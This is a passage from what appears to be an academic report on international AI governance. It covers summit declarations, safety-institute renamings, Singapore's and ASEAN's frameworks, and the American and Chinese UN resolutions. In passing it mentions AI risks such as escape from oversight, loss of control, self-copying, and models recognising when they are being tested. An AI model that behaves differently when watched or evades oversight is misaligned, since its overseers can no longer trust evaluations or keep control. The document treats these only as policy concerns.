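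Britain objected for almost the opposite reason, saying that the text did not make global governance clear enough or go far enough on national security. That criticism fits the text, from which France had dropped most of what Britain had put on the agenda at Bletchley. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added that Britain would join only those initiatives that were in its national interest.

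But Britain signed in New Delhi a year later, although the text there was even vaguer about security, so its stated reason for not signing in Paris cannot be the whole explanation. The United States also declined to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, which suggests that Britain may not have wanted to differ from Washington, though neither government has said so.

### New Delhi, February 2026

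India was the first host from the Global South. It wanted to shift the summits' focus from how a few companies could build powerful models safely to how poorer countries could get access to AI and use it in farming, health care, schools and courts. Singh and colleagues describe this as part of India's search for a "third way" between the major AI powers. The government also used the summit to attract business, and its technology minister said India expected more than $200 billion in AI and deep-tech investment over the next two years.

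The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), opens with a Sanskrit maxim about welfare for all. Its seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing power. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

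During the preparations, one of the seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing and evaluation. The declaration instead mentions a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The content may be much the same, but governments removed the word "safety", which had given the series its name.

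The declaration scores 0. It mentions security, which might earn a point for coverage from a generous reader, but it never links the word to serious harm, and "security" could equally mean protection against ordinary hacking.

The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether organisations are counted. TRT World reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed by 21 February, and some outlets gave the total as 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. This report uses the figure of 90 countries.

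The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration. It did not call for global governance of AI, so the United States could sign even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in it governments promised to respect national sovereignty.

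That week the United States and India also signed a joint declaration in favour of entrepreneurship and innovation, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. India delayed the release of the summit declaration by a day to collect more signatures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took America's support as a sign that the agenda suited AI companies.

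China's signature is less surprising, since China had also signed at Bletchley and in Paris. The New Delhi text offered wider access to AI and placed no duty on Chinese developers. The G20's AI principles, which China accepted in 2019, were similarly undemanding.

### More signatures, weaker text

The table gives the highest-scoring clause on safety in each government text.

| Text | Countries | United States | China | Severe risks named | Score |
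|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Cyber and biological misuse, problems of control | 3 (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | None | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons, escape from oversight | 4 (1, 1, 0, 2) |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | None | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |
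| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | None | 0 (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Singh and colleagues found the same trend as the scores with a simpler method, counting references to AI safety: 15 at Bletchley, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts can mislead, since one of the six in Paris is just the name of the Bletchley summit.

The New Delhi text is the first from these summits to pass Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of 65 states. Its signatories did not accept a safety norm, however, so this is not a cascade of safety norms. The life cycle theory also predicts that clear clauses against physical harm will spread furthest. But only 27 countries backed the clause on chemical and biological weapons, which disappeared at the next summit, while 90 backed the New Delhi text, which has no such clause.

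Localization explains part of this. India tied AI governance to existing ideas about development and shared welfare and dropped the language of danger, much as Acharya would expect. But France, whose position and history differ from India's, had already dropped the thresholds. Since two such different hosts cut the same clauses, local beliefs cannot be the main reason. A simpler explanation is that both wanted investment and many signatories, and detailed promises about severe risk helped attract neither.

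### The companies' promises in New Delhi

Companies made new promises in New Delhi too. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. The signatories agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data about how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly.

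| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, later 20 | 13 |
| Main promise | Publish a framework for severe risks | Publish data on use; test in more languages |
| Deadline | Before the next summit | Before the next summit, for the data on use |
| If a model is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | No provision |
| Reporting | Public, with exceptions; more detail to trusted outsiders | Through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework |

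*The Big Picture* (2026), an account by the consultancy The Asia Group, is the source for the deadline and the reporting channel. Reporting through the Hiroshima framework would improve on what was agreed in Seoul, though Meta has not yet used the framework.

Neither promise is a safety-relevant commitment in the sense used here. Data on use may help governments prepare for changes in employment, and testing in more languages would make models more useful to billions of people. Such testing could also improve safety if companies checked whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hindi or Swahili as in English, but the published descriptions mention reliability and access, not refusals.

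The companies' Seoul commitments remained in place alongside the new promises, but the summit did not follow up on the eight signatories that lacked a full framework. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe risks from AI, complained that participants had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, telling Fortune that "any commitments at all" were a good sign and might lead to binding agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

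### The institutes and their new names

Britain's most widely copied idea was its AI Safety Institute, a government body with technical staff who could test frontier models themselves. The United States, Singapore and the EU, among others, set up similar bodies, a pattern that Singh and colleagues call the "Bletchley effect". An institute is easier to copy than a law because a government can set one up without imposing new duties on companies. The government also gains experts of its own.

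In Seoul, leaders said they intended to connect the AI safety institutes and listed possible joint work, including shared evaluations and datasets, information about models, and the monitoring of harms and incidents. The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten members, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' texts in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not take part.

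Members have since run joint exercises to test the same models in several languages and try out methods for evaluating AI agents. This work matters because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they phrase the questions or score the answers differently. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, members continued to work out common practice at a later meeting in Seoul and have published a document on it. The network can make tests more comparable, but it has no power to keep a model off the market.

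Within a year of the Paris summit, the word "safety" had gone from the most important names:

- Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the summit.
- The United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.
- The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

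The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the network's new focus reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that all ten members, including the United States, were still in the network at that point. A neutral name may have made it easier for an American administration hostile to global governance to stay, though the British government did not give this as a reason.

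The institutes' work has changed less than their names. Singh and colleagues report that the institutes now concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and have moved away from bias and freedom of speech. Cyberattacks and biological threats were central to the Bletchley Declaration, so the institutes have stayed close to the original agenda on these subjects. Loss of control was also central to the declaration, but it fits less easily under "security", "standards" or "innovation", the terms used in the new names.

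The larger change is in the institutes' purpose. In 2024 the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. The network's new name describes a method, and governments can measure a model without having a view on how to respond to a bad result. CAISI's mandate favours innovation as well as national security, so it might run the same test as before and draw a different conclusion.

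### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley participants also asked for a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, chairs it. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

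While the summit hosts added jobs, energy and development to the agenda, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report. They removed bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright from the second edition to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, and left those subjects to other assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel. The report still has chapters on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the renamed British institute helps run its secretariat.

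The report's list of governments that nominated panel members includes every country that signed at Bletchley, among them China and India, except the United States. The United States has the most frontier developers, and it has apparently left the scientific panel while staying in the institutes' network.

The report's influence is also limited by design. Its writers have full discretion over the content, but they make no policy recommendations. They can tell ministers that reliable testing has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but they cannot advise ministers to require better tests.

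### Was safety crowded out?

On one reading of the summits, commercial and diplomatic interests pushed safety aside. The thresholds ministers had planned are missing from the text of the summit they were meant for. The scores fall from 4 to 1 to 0, and the companies' latest promises do not address severe risk. Some policymakers at New Delhi told Fortune that Paris had begun a shift from governance to commerce, and Nolan describes an event that often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

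Others see a sensible division of labour. A meeting of 90 governments, most of which host no frontier developer, is a poor place to negotiate thresholds for biological risk. Those governments have good reason to care more about access, and they might not have attended a summit about dangers created by companies elsewhere. Specialists can meanwhile work on severe risks in the institutes and the report. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seems to have accepted this arrangement. In a foreword to the 2026 report, he called safety and security "critical priorities" and praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities. His government published a declaration that month that did not include such thresholds.

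The second reading is right about research, which has continued and in some respects become more focused, but not about commitments. The institutes and the report can assess whether a model is dangerous, but they cannot commit a government or a company to act. Governments and companies had begun to make such commitments at the summits. Nobody moved the ministers' work on thresholds to another forum in the series. The companies' thresholds remain in place, but only the few governments that now require safety frameworks by law have a declared role in checking them. France returned to frontier safety in November 2026, in a separate declaration with far fewer signatories.

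Wider participation could still help safety if the new participants later make stronger commitments. The 2027 summit in Geneva will be the first chance to see whether they do. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use it to discuss an international body to audit AI models independently, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Developing countries could then draw on tests that only large companies and a few state institutes can afford today. Singh and colleagues admit that the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog.

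## Singapore's framework and the ASEAN guide

In February 2024 the digital ministers of ASEAN's then ten member states endorsed a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. Much of it came from a framework that Singapore had published four years earlier. The guide is a good test of Acharya's theory of localization, which he also tested on ASEAN. Singapore was the credible local sponsor that the theory requires, but in its own framework it had asked little of companies on severe risk or outside checks, even before ASEAN began drafting.

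### A manual for companies

Singapore launched the first edition of its framework in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its Recommendation. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, published the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Singapore had taken part in expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, and the regulator used feedback from both.

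The framework has only two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. Most of the text explains how a company can apply them in internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with customers and others.

The framework gives companies practical advice on how much human oversight an AI system needs. A company first decides what it wants from the system, such as lower costs. It then estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, and places the system in one of four boxes on a grid, which helps it choose among three levels of oversight. With a human "in the loop", the system only advises, as when a doctor makes the final diagnosis. With a human "over the loop", a person supervises and can take control. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone.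 PDPC considers this acceptable for an online shop that recommends food, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the customer still decides whether to buy.

Singapore's authorities also wrote a self-assessment guide, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), with help from more than 60 organisations. It turns the framework into a list of questions and suggests ways to answer each one.

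### What ASEAN copied

ASEAN (2024) borrows more from Singapore's framework than it acknowledges. It names the framework as one example of existing work and says that its risk assessment template is adapted from the self-assessment guide.

| Part of the text | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two | Seven, including security and safety |
| Areas of company practice | Governance, human involvement, operations, communication | The same four, with the same descriptions |
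| Choice of oversight | Grid of probability and severity, three levels | The same grid and levels, plus three categories of risk |
| Risk assessment | Questions in five sections | A shorter list in the same five sections |
| Examples | Mostly international companies, such as Mastercard and Facebook | Six organisations, three of them Singaporean |

The shared wording includes a grammatical slip, "its" for "their", in the description of a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite". The first question in both risk assessments is whether the organisation has a clear purpose for the system, and both give operational efficiency and cost reduction as the examples.

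The three Singaporean examples are the health technology firm UCARE.AI, the Ministry of Education and the government's Smart Nation Group. The others are Aboitiz from the Philippines, Gojek from Indonesia and the global consultancy EY. UCARE.AI's entry still describes how the firm followed Singapore's "Model AI Governance Framework". The risk template also gives "PDPA" as an example of a data protection law, and the footnote leads to a Singaporean publication, although Malaysia and Thailand have acts with the same initials.

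The ASEAN guide's principles have more mixed origins. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, traces them to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They also match the properties covered by AI Verify, a testing tool from Singapore, but such lists are so common that the match is weak evidence of Singapore's influence. The case for that influence rests on the guide's practical sections, where the wording is too close to Singapore's framework to be a coincidence.

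The 2024 guide covers "traditional" AI, which classifies, predicts or recommends. For generative AI, ASEAN only listed risks and proposed that a new working group adapt the guide. Singapore again published a framework first, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), in June, and ministers released a supplement to the ASEAN guide, ASEAN (2025), seven months later. The supplement's policy recommendations follow the nine headings of Singapore's framework, which include incident reporting and end with "Safety and Alignment Research & Development" and "AI for Public Good". Member states can again choose whether to adopt the recommendations (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*).

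### The EU's rival offer

While ASEAN was drafting its guide, European officials toured Asia to promote their own approach. They hoped the AI Act would become a global benchmark, as the EU's data protection law had. Their talks included Singapore and the Philippines, according to OODA Loop's summary of an early Reuters report. Seven people close to the talks said the response was lukewarm. A Singaporean official said the country preferred to see how the technology developed before changing its rules.

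Officials in three ASEAN states gave a similar reason in Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, published in October 2023. They thought the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. One official wanted "guardrails" but added, "We still want innovation." Reuters had seen a confidential draft of the guide. Unlike the EU's planned law, the draft did not define any unacceptable risks.

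ASEAN had sent the draft to companies for comment, including Meta, IBM and Google. Reuters reported their approval but no specific changes they had requested. Technology executives said a light approach would limit compliance costs in a region whose laws were already complex. An IBM vice-president was pleased that the guide resembled a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. Meta and Google did not respond to Reuters.

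This shows that some companies liked the draft, but not that they changed it. They may have influenced it earlier, through Singapore. PDPC thanked Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, among many others, for feedback on the framework that ASEAN later copied. Any changes they requested in 2019 could have reached the ASEAN guide without any lobbying of ASEAN.

The EU's effort had some success. ASEAN drew on the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines, though it declined to imitate Europe's binding rules. A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the EU wanted similar principles rather than full harmonisation.

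### Acharya's conditions

Non-interference was still a strong norm. ASEAN states that the guide does not replace any existing or future national law, and each government can decide how far to use it. But Acharya also expects some other local norm to look inadequate, and in this case no earlier policy had failed. ASEAN had no common text on AI. Its digital plan for 2025 had already called for one, and the arrival of ChatGPT made the need more urgent.

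Singapore was a credible sponsor. It had five years of experience with its own framework and hosted the meeting at which ministers endorsed the guide, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The drafters consulted every member state, as well as outside partners and industry, so governments could treat the text as ASEAN's own. Although American companies and the World Economic Forum had helped Singapore develop its framework, Singapore was a fellow member of ASEAN, unlike the Europeans, who were promoting their own law.

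AI norms could also be grafted onto many existing rules and practices. The ASEAN guide lists data protection rules in six member states and advises companies to check AI systems against them. Companies can add AI to the work of their existing risk committees. Reuters contrasted the guide's advice to respect cultural differences with the EU's approach, but that advice expands on a paragraph in Singapore's framework about companies that operate in several countries.

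The expected gain in legitimacy is harder to measure. Smerchuar (2026), in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks*, argues that aligning with global texts gives ASEAN a diplomatic way into international discussions of AI. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) interprets the guide as a refusal to take sides between the great powers. A regional text would have been useful to governments that were hearing from both Brussels and Tokyo, which was promoting the G7's Hiroshima process.

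The conditions were therefore mostly favourable, as they had been for ASEAN's security forum in the 1990s. By comparison, the EU's offer reached the same governments at about the same time but had no local sponsor, and it met resistance. However, it would also have cost companies more, and Reuters noted that Japan and South Korea, which are not in ASEAN, were taking a similarly relaxed approach. A wish not to burden a young industry explains the response to the EU at least as well as ASEAN's norms do.

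ASEAN's close copying also does not fit easily with Acharya's theory. Acharya describes local actors who rework a foreign idea, but ASEAN kept the core of Singapore's text largely unchanged. Most of the reworking happened in Singapore, when officials turned international principles into a manual for companies.

### Severe risk, outside checks and incidents

Singapore's framework left out severe risks from the start. The Personal Data Protection Commission excluded "catastrophic failure due to cyber-attacks" on organisations that depend heavily on AI, and it left the danger of AI "falling into hands of wrong people" to other research. It did, however, advise companies to ensure that a person could take control of a safety-critical system or that the system could shut down safely.

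ASEAN kept this advice and applied it more widely. Under the principle of security and safety, developers and deployers should take precautions so that, if a system makes unsafe decisions, people can intervene or the system can "safely disengage itself". The main example is a self-driving car that injures pedestrians.

The table scores the clauses on the same scale as before, with points for obligation, precision, delegation and coverage in brackets.

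| Subject | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN guide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control or shutdown | Prudent for safety-critical systems: 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) | Advised for unsafe decisions in general: 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Outside checks | Audits of algorithms at a regulator's request: 2 (0, 1, 1, 0) | Records that would make an outside assessment possible: 1 (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Reporting of problems | To the company's own management: 1 (0, 1, 0, 0) | To the company's own management: 1 (0, 1, 0, 0) |

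The ASEAN guide lost a point for delegation, as Acharya's theory predicts for an ASEAN text, while the G7's Hiroshima code lost none. But the evidence is thin, because the provision ASEAN dropped was already narrow. Singapore's annex on audits was mostly a warning about their cost, and PDPC recommended audits only when they would clearly help an investigation.

Non-interference also does not explain the omission well. The norm protects governments from one another, and a national regulator can audit a company in its own country without violating it. Non-interference could explain why ASEAN created no regional inspector and did not ask governments to report on their progress. Concern for business better explains the light treatment of companies, and The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* calls the guide "business-friendly" in its headline.

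ASEAN also cut material from the self-assessment guide. The World Economic Forum version suggests that companies could keep a blacklist of uses likely to cause "overall harm and direct injury", and that a separate team could validate a system before release. Neither suggestion is in ASEAN's template. Companies should document and correct errors, but they have no duty to tell a regulator about an accident.

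The 2024 guide's list of risks from generative AI covers convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright, privacy and bias. It omits weapons and loss of control, although Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines had signed the Bletchley Declaration three months earlier. The draft was already circulating when they signed, which may explain the omission. ASEAN's supplement gives these risks their own heading, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which puts severe risk on the regional agenda but leaves it for later.

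### Uptake in four countries

Several ASEAN members had AI policies before the guide could have influenced them. In June 2024, Fong found specific policies on AI governance in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned AI governance in broader plans, while Brunei and Laos had neither. Indonesia's guidelines were voluntary and addressed only businesses, but Thailand was already trying to introduce mandatory standards.

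Smerchuar compared policy documents from four countries, published between 2019 and 2026, with the principles of UNESCO, the OECD and ASEAN. The table groups the results.

| | Singapore | Vietnam | Indonesia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness, privacy | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Accountability, human oversight, safety, robustness | Strong | Moderate | Emerging | Emerging |
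| Institutional capacity | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Readiness to implement | High | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Safety is among the weaker subjects in Indonesia and Thailand. Governments can endorse fairness in a strategy without creating anything new, but human oversight and risk management require people to carry them out. Countries have also adapted the principles to their own politics, with Indonesia linking AI ethics to Pancasila, its official state philosophy, and Vietnam emphasising control over data. Localization therefore seems to have continued inside the member states after ASEAN finished its text.

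The ratings are one researcher's qualitative judgements, with no published cut-off between "moderate" and "emerging". They also cannot show that the guide had any effect. Singapore scores highest largely because of its own framework, which ASEAN copied. For the other three countries, a principle that appears in both UNESCO's text and ASEAN's could have come from either.

At least two countries have gone beyond the guide. Singapore's voluntary guidelines now also cover AI agents, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026 and places binding duties on those who supply or use high-risk systems. The law is closer to the EU's approach than to ASEAN's, but the resemblance does not show that the European tour persuaded Vietnam. Smerchuar lists Vietnam's national strategy among the documents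 examined, but not this law, so the rating of "moderate" may be out of date.

### Too weak to matter, or a usable start?

The guide has no enforcement mechanism. Fong warns that its flexibility could make it ineffective, and Smerchuar writes that it leaves accountability largely to national governments and companies. Smerchuar recommends keeping the guide voluntary while member states pass binding rules for high-risk uses in fields such as health care and finance.

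Fong nevertheless thinks a light approach is right for the region, because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ greatly in their ability to regulate. In Fong's view, the guide gives members a minimum to build on and a reason to start or continue talking. A ministry in Laos can use the guide's definitions and questions without hiring a team to write them.

That benefit has limits, because most of the guide is for companies. ASEAN advises governments to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote testing tools and inform the public. It does not explain how to set up a regulator or a body that can test models, the help a government with few experts would most need. Small firms may struggle too. Fong expects compliance to cost them more per employee than it costs large firms, and ASEAN concedes that a central ethics board may be too much for them.

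The guide is a reasonable start for ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or estimating hospital bills. Most organisations in the region use AI that others have built, and the guide gives them some leverage over those developers. It suggests contracts that oblige a developer to disclose how it trained a model and which safeguards it added. A hospital could insist on these terms when buying a diagnostic system, even where no law requires them.

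The 2024 ASEAN guide is too weak to matter for severe risks, more because of what it omits than because it is voluntary. A company could follow it completely without testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or reporting a dangerous failure to a government.

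## American and Chinese proposals at the United Nations

In March 2024 the United States led a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July China led one on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries build, use and govern AI themselves. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

The cooperation was brief. By the summer of 2026 the American government was rejecting any global governance of AI, and China had founded its own AI organisation outside the UN system.

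### Two resolutions with a shared vocabulary

The American draft in the UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), started with 55 sponsors, including Japan, Britain, Brazil, Kenya and most of the EU. The Chinese draft, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), started with 28, mostly from Africa and Asia. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both lists.

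These early lists show two camps, which had disappeared by the time the resolutions were adopted. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution, and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". Bloomberg (2024), however, described the Chinese resolution as largely symbolic and part of a tug of war between Beijing and Washington.

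| | American resolution, March 2024 | Chinese resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 123 | More than 140 |
| Military uses | Excluded | Excluded |
| Risks | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, accidents, malicious actors | Misuse "could pose potential risks and challenges" |
| Testing before deployment | Encouraged | No request |
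| Reporting of incidents | Encouraged | No request |

China's drafters reused a good deal of American wording. The American definition of trustworthy AI is a long sentence that becomes ungrammatical halfway through, where systems "whose life cycle includes the stages" of design, testing and so on "are such that they are human-centric". The Chinese text repeats this sentence, including the grammatical error, but omits the requirement that systems preserve privacy.

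The American resolution recognised the need for cooperation to promote a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China also borrowed this phrase, giving it a separate paragraph that called on the international community to promote such an environment. On the day the Chinese resolution was adopted without a vote, Fu used the phrase to criticise Washington, which had just proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips. He said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The drafts do not show who first suggested the phrase, but the American government had accepted it in its own resolution.

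The Chinese resolution is about capacity-building, which may explain why it leaves out the American clauses on testing and incident reporting. This explanation is simpler than what Acharya calls pruning, though the omission resembles it. The preamble reaffirms the American resolution, so the earlier clauses still stand.

Both governments also excluded military AI. Fu told reporters that the military side was very important and that China would support a separate resolution on it. The Assembly has since adopted several. This exclusion made agreement easier, but it left systems built for military use outside the civilian clause on testing.

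### What the sponsors had written elsewhere

China had taken a firmer line on safety in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the initiative set out in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It proposed a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. It also proposed that developers ensure AI "always remains under human control" and that countries work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Within a week of Xi's speech, China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The mission listed it under several agenda items, including sustainable development and the ban on biological weapons.

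The rest of the initiative was about power between countries. China argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and that none should form "exclusive groups" to hold others back. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which in practice would cover American limits on chip exports.

In *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Li (2024) wrote that the July resolution embodied the initiative's core principles. The resolution does include equal opportunity and help for developing countries, but it omits human control, risk-based testing and terrorist misuse, and it softens the initiative's attack on coercive measures.

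The American government had also used stronger wording before it went to the UN. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they could copy themselves. The UN resolution mentions none of these dangers. In the next table, the scores for obligation, precision, delegation and coverage are in brackets.

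| Text | Clause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Red-team models for named dangers, with outside help | 5 (1, 1, 1, 2) |
| China's initiative, October 2023 | Test by level of risk and keep AI under human control | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| American resolution, March 2024 | Test for risks before deployment | 2 (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| American resolution, March 2024 | Let users and third parties report flaws and incidents | 3 (0, 1, 1, 1) |
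| Chinese resolution, July 2024 | Minimise AI's risks, as an aim of cooperation | 1 (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Even the higher American scores are slightly too generous. The Assembly encouraged states to promote trustworthy AI "where appropriate" by, among other things, "encouraging" effective measures for testing, so a government could comply merely by encouraging others to adopt them. In the resolution's firmest sentence, the Assembly asks states and others to stop using systems that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This request protects people from abuses such as unlawful surveillance and has little to do with catastrophic accidents, although it resembles a limit on acceptable risk.

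### Was the support bought with vague wording?

Four months before the American resolution, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. They therefore did not need to leave severe risks out of their UN texts to satisfy each other. They may have done so for the other 191 members, most of which had not been at Bletchley and had more immediate concerns.

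No published draft shows that the sponsors gave up a stronger clause in exchange for support. The Assembly took up both the American and Chinese resolutions under an agenda item on economic and social development, where a clause on biological weapons would have been out of place. One of the longest paragraphs in the American resolution has seven points on helping developing countries, including through funding, infrastructure and technology. The sponsors therefore seem to have won support partly through weak language on safety and partly through promises about development.

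Adoption without a vote requires only that no government object, so it overstates support. Sponsorship is a better measure, and both resolutions had more than 65 sponsors, the number at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm cascade. But a sponsor only has to add its name, and the Assembly created no procedure for checking whether anyone then encouraged testing. The sponsor counts are therefore weak evidence of whether a safety norm had spread.

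### Access and capacity as conditions of legitimacy

Many developing countries see capacity-building as a condition of legitimate rules rather than a distraction from safety. Part of their case is about who writes the rules. Natorski notes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant AI governance forums. A government that had no part in writing the G7's code has little reason to feel bound by it.

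The other part is practical, because testing a model takes computing power, data and trained staff, and a country without them has to trust what foreign companies and governments tell it. It may also get few of the benefits that are supposed to justify the risks. To these countries, a safety rule without any means of using it can look like one more advantage for those who already have the technology.

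The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to carry out the commitments they had already made, with financing and measurable progress. Neither 2024 resolution meets that standard, and the promises on access are as weak as those on safety. States would transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner refuse, and no paragraph gives a sum or a deadline. China's resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report on developing countries' problems, to be written "within existing resources". A later UN report, listed in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), concerned voluntary financing for capacity-building.

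China presents itself as the champion of this position. In December 2024 Fu told the Security Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people (Zhang 2024, *China's envoy*). China also has an interest in the position, because a rule against "discriminatory barriers" would help Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk 2026) treats Chinese diplomacy at the UN as a bid for influence at America's expense. That may be right, but many countries that support China on this wanted access to AI anyway.

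### The Global Digital Compact, the panel and the dialogue

Both resolutions referred to the forthcoming Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments committed to a global dialogue on AI, which the Assembly set up in an August 2025 resolution, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

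The dialogue combines the American and Chinese strands of 2024. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safe AI and capacity-building among its four themes. But the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* is closer to the Chinese strand. Governments are to discuss cooperation and share good practice so that AI can serve the UN's development goals and narrow digital divides. The mandate does not include negotiating rules. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), China's deputy foreign minister welcomed both bodies as platforms for building consensus.

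The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than had signed the New Delhi declaration in February.

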